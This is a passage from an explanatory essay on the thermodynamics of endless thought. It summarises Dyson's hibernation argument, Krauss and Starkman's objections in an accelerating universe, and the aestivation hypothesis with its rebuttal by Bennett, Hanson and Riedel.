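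The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and astronomers expect it to make the Earth too hot for life in roughly a billion years, long before the heat death. If so, saving low entropy for the far future would not help anyone who stayed here. Lozada concludes that the cost of this entropy limit is probably close to zero.

### Dyson's endless thought

In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) argued that a finite store of energy could support an endless amount of thought, even after the stars have gone out. He assumed that the universe would keep expanding and cooling. He also assumed that consciousness depends on how matter is arranged, so beings could move from flesh and blood into some colder form.

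His main hypothesis was about speed. If all the energies in a creature and its surroundings shrink by the same factor, he proposed, it has the same experiences, only more slowly by that factor. A being that runs at 150 K would think half as fast as one at 300 K. Each thought would also take half the energy, since disposing of a given amount of entropy takes heat in proportion to temperature. The being therefore uses only a quarter of the power. In general,

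power = kfQT²

where k is Boltzmann's constant, Q is the entropy that one moment of consciousness produces, and f sets the speed of thought at one moment per second at 300 K. Dyson estimated Q from the 200 watts that a person gives off and got about 10²³ bits.

If the being keeps cooling down, its speed of thought and its power use both fall towards zero, but its power use falls faster. It can then have infinitely many thoughts using a finite amount of energy. In the same way, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, but the sum of their squares, 1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …, never exceeds 1.65.

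Dyson found that a being can't get rid of its waste heat below a certain temperature, because the most power that a given number of electrons can radiate falls with the cube of the temperature, faster than the power the being uses. For a society as complex as humanity, with as many electrons as the Earth's living things contain, that temperature is about 10⁻²¹ K. The society would have to stay at least that warm, so it would eventually use up its energy.

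His solution was for the society to hibernate, thinking for part of the time and then sleeping while its radiator gets rid of the accumulated heat. Suppose the society lowers its temperature in proportion to t^(−p), where t is the age of the universe, and reduces the fraction of time it spends awake at the same rate. Averaged over waking and sleeping, its speed of thought then falls as t^(−2p) and its power use as t^(−3p). The total amount of thought is infinite if p is at most ½, and the total energy used is finite if p is more than ⅓.

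With Dyson's chosen exponent of ⅜, a society that started at 300 K would be running at 9.5 K when the universe is 10,000 times its present age. It would be awake 3% of the time and use about a 32,000th of its original power. Each ten-thousandfold increase in the age of the universe would multiply its total thoughts by ten. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as humanity would need 6 × 10³⁰ joules to last forever, about as much as the Sun radiates in a few hours.

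The society would also need to store its memories, and a digital memory made from a finite number of atoms eventually fills up. Dyson suggested storing information in a continuous quantity, such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expands, the society could measure the angle to more decimal places, though the capacity would grow only with the logarithm of time.

Dyson's result mathematically resembles Solow's economy, in which a finite stock lasts forever because output per unit of the resource has no ceiling. Dyson had a physical reason for assuming no ceiling, because a thought takes less energy in a colder universe, while Solow chose a formula with that property. But Dyson's result is weaker in one respect. His society experiences less each year, although its total experience is infinite, whereas consumption in Solow's model stays constant.

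### Krauss and Starkman's reply

In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy, known as the cosmological constant. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman worked out that in such a universe, distant galaxies will recede too fast for Dyson's society ever to reach them, which leaves it a finite supply of energy. Dyson had already assumed a finite supply, so this limit alone doesn't refute his argument.

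Temperature is the more serious problem. In an accelerating universe, space has a constant background of radiation at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. The society can't stay colder than this without running a refrigerator, which uses more energy than the cold saves. Each thought therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, and a finite store can support only a finite number of thoughts. By Landauer's limit, the energy needed to erase a bit could fall to about 10⁻³⁰ of what it is at today's background temperature, but no further. Resource productivity therefore has an upper limit, although an enormously high one.

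Krauss and Starkman argued that Dyson's plan would fail even if the expansion weren't accelerating. A hibernating society needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while everyone is asleep. At very low temperatures, thermal energy also falls below the gaps between the energy levels of any object of fixed size, so the object practically stops radiating. Computing without erasing anything would avoid using the energy that Landauer's principle requires for erasure, but a system with a finite memory could then only rearrange the same data, because it has to erase something before it can learn anything new.

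The alarm clock objection is the weakest, since a society could keep many clocks and wake often to repair them, although the chance that all of them fail never falls to zero. The memory argument is stronger, but it applies to machines with a finite number of distinct states. In *The Beginning and the End*, Clément Vidal (2013) reports that Dyson answered it by proposing analog computers, which work with continuous quantities, instead of digital ones. Vidal adds that Dyson's plan fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

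So the outcome depends mainly on the future of the universe's expansion. Observations of millions of galaxies by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument have hinted that the acceleration may be weakening, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Even in Krauss and Starkman's pessimistic account, the energy within reach could support beings with a metabolism like ours for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

### Waiting for a colder universe

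If thought takes less energy as the universe cools, a civilisation might save its energy for later. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, used this idea to explain why astronomers have found no signs of aliens. They suggested that advanced civilisations may have gathered resources long ago and gone to sleep until the universe is colder, much as some animals aestivate, or sleep through the hot summer.

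The sky is now at about 2.7 K and will reach its lowest temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today, and the energy in the Earth's mass would support more computing than all the matter in the observable universe could now.

The practical gain would be smaller, because at 10⁻³⁰ K even a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10⁻⁸ K more realistic, because below that temperature most errors come from quantum effects, which further cooling doesn't reduce. At that temperature, the gain would be a factor of about 300 million.

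Waiting also requires patience and a very low risk of disaster. Waiting 1.4 trillion years for a 10³⁰-fold gain is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of losing everything stays below about one in 20 billion. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a mature civilisation would have eliminated most dangers, and that sleepers would not notice the delay.

A colder future sky would offer little advantage for most physical tasks. An engine running between a store at 300 K and today's sky can already turn up to 99.1% of the heat into work, so further cooling could add less than 1%. The 10³⁰ advantage applies only to tasks such as erasing bits, whose minimum work is proportional to the temperature at which they release heat.

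Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that even for computing there is no reason to wait yet. They point out that anything that hasn't reached equilibrium can absorb the entropy from erasing bits, so it need not be radiated into space. Each bit erased requires one bit of entropy to be absorbed, whatever the temperature of the universe.

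Suppose a civilisation has two blocks of metal, one at 400 K and the other at 300 K, and each takes 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. An ideal engine between them can power a machine that erases bits and puts their entropy into the cooler block. When both blocks reach 350 K, their total entropy has risen by 20.6 joules per kelvin, enough to erase about 2 × 10²⁴ bits. This process releases no heat to the sky, so the civilisation would gain nothing by waiting for the sky to cool. Sandberg and colleagues had in effect assumed a store that could supply energy but not absorb entropy.

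Waiting begins to pay only when all the matter within reach has come to a single temperature and the one remaining difference is between that matter and the sky. The number of bits that a civilisation can then erase is proportional to

x − 1 − ln x

where x is the temperature of the matter divided by that of the sky. If the matter is 10 times as hot as the sky, this comes to 6.7, and if the civilisation waits until it is 100 times as hot, it comes to 94.4, about 14 times as much. If the civilisation instead used each small difference as soon as it appeared, it would get almost nothing.

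Even then, a civilisation might not have to wait. Bennett and colleagues suggest that it could enclose part of the sky's radiation in a large insulated box and put entropy there too, repeating this until it had used all the matter it could reach. The universe today is full of hot stars, cold planets and unburned fuel, so they conclude that aliens have no thermodynamic reason to be asleep.
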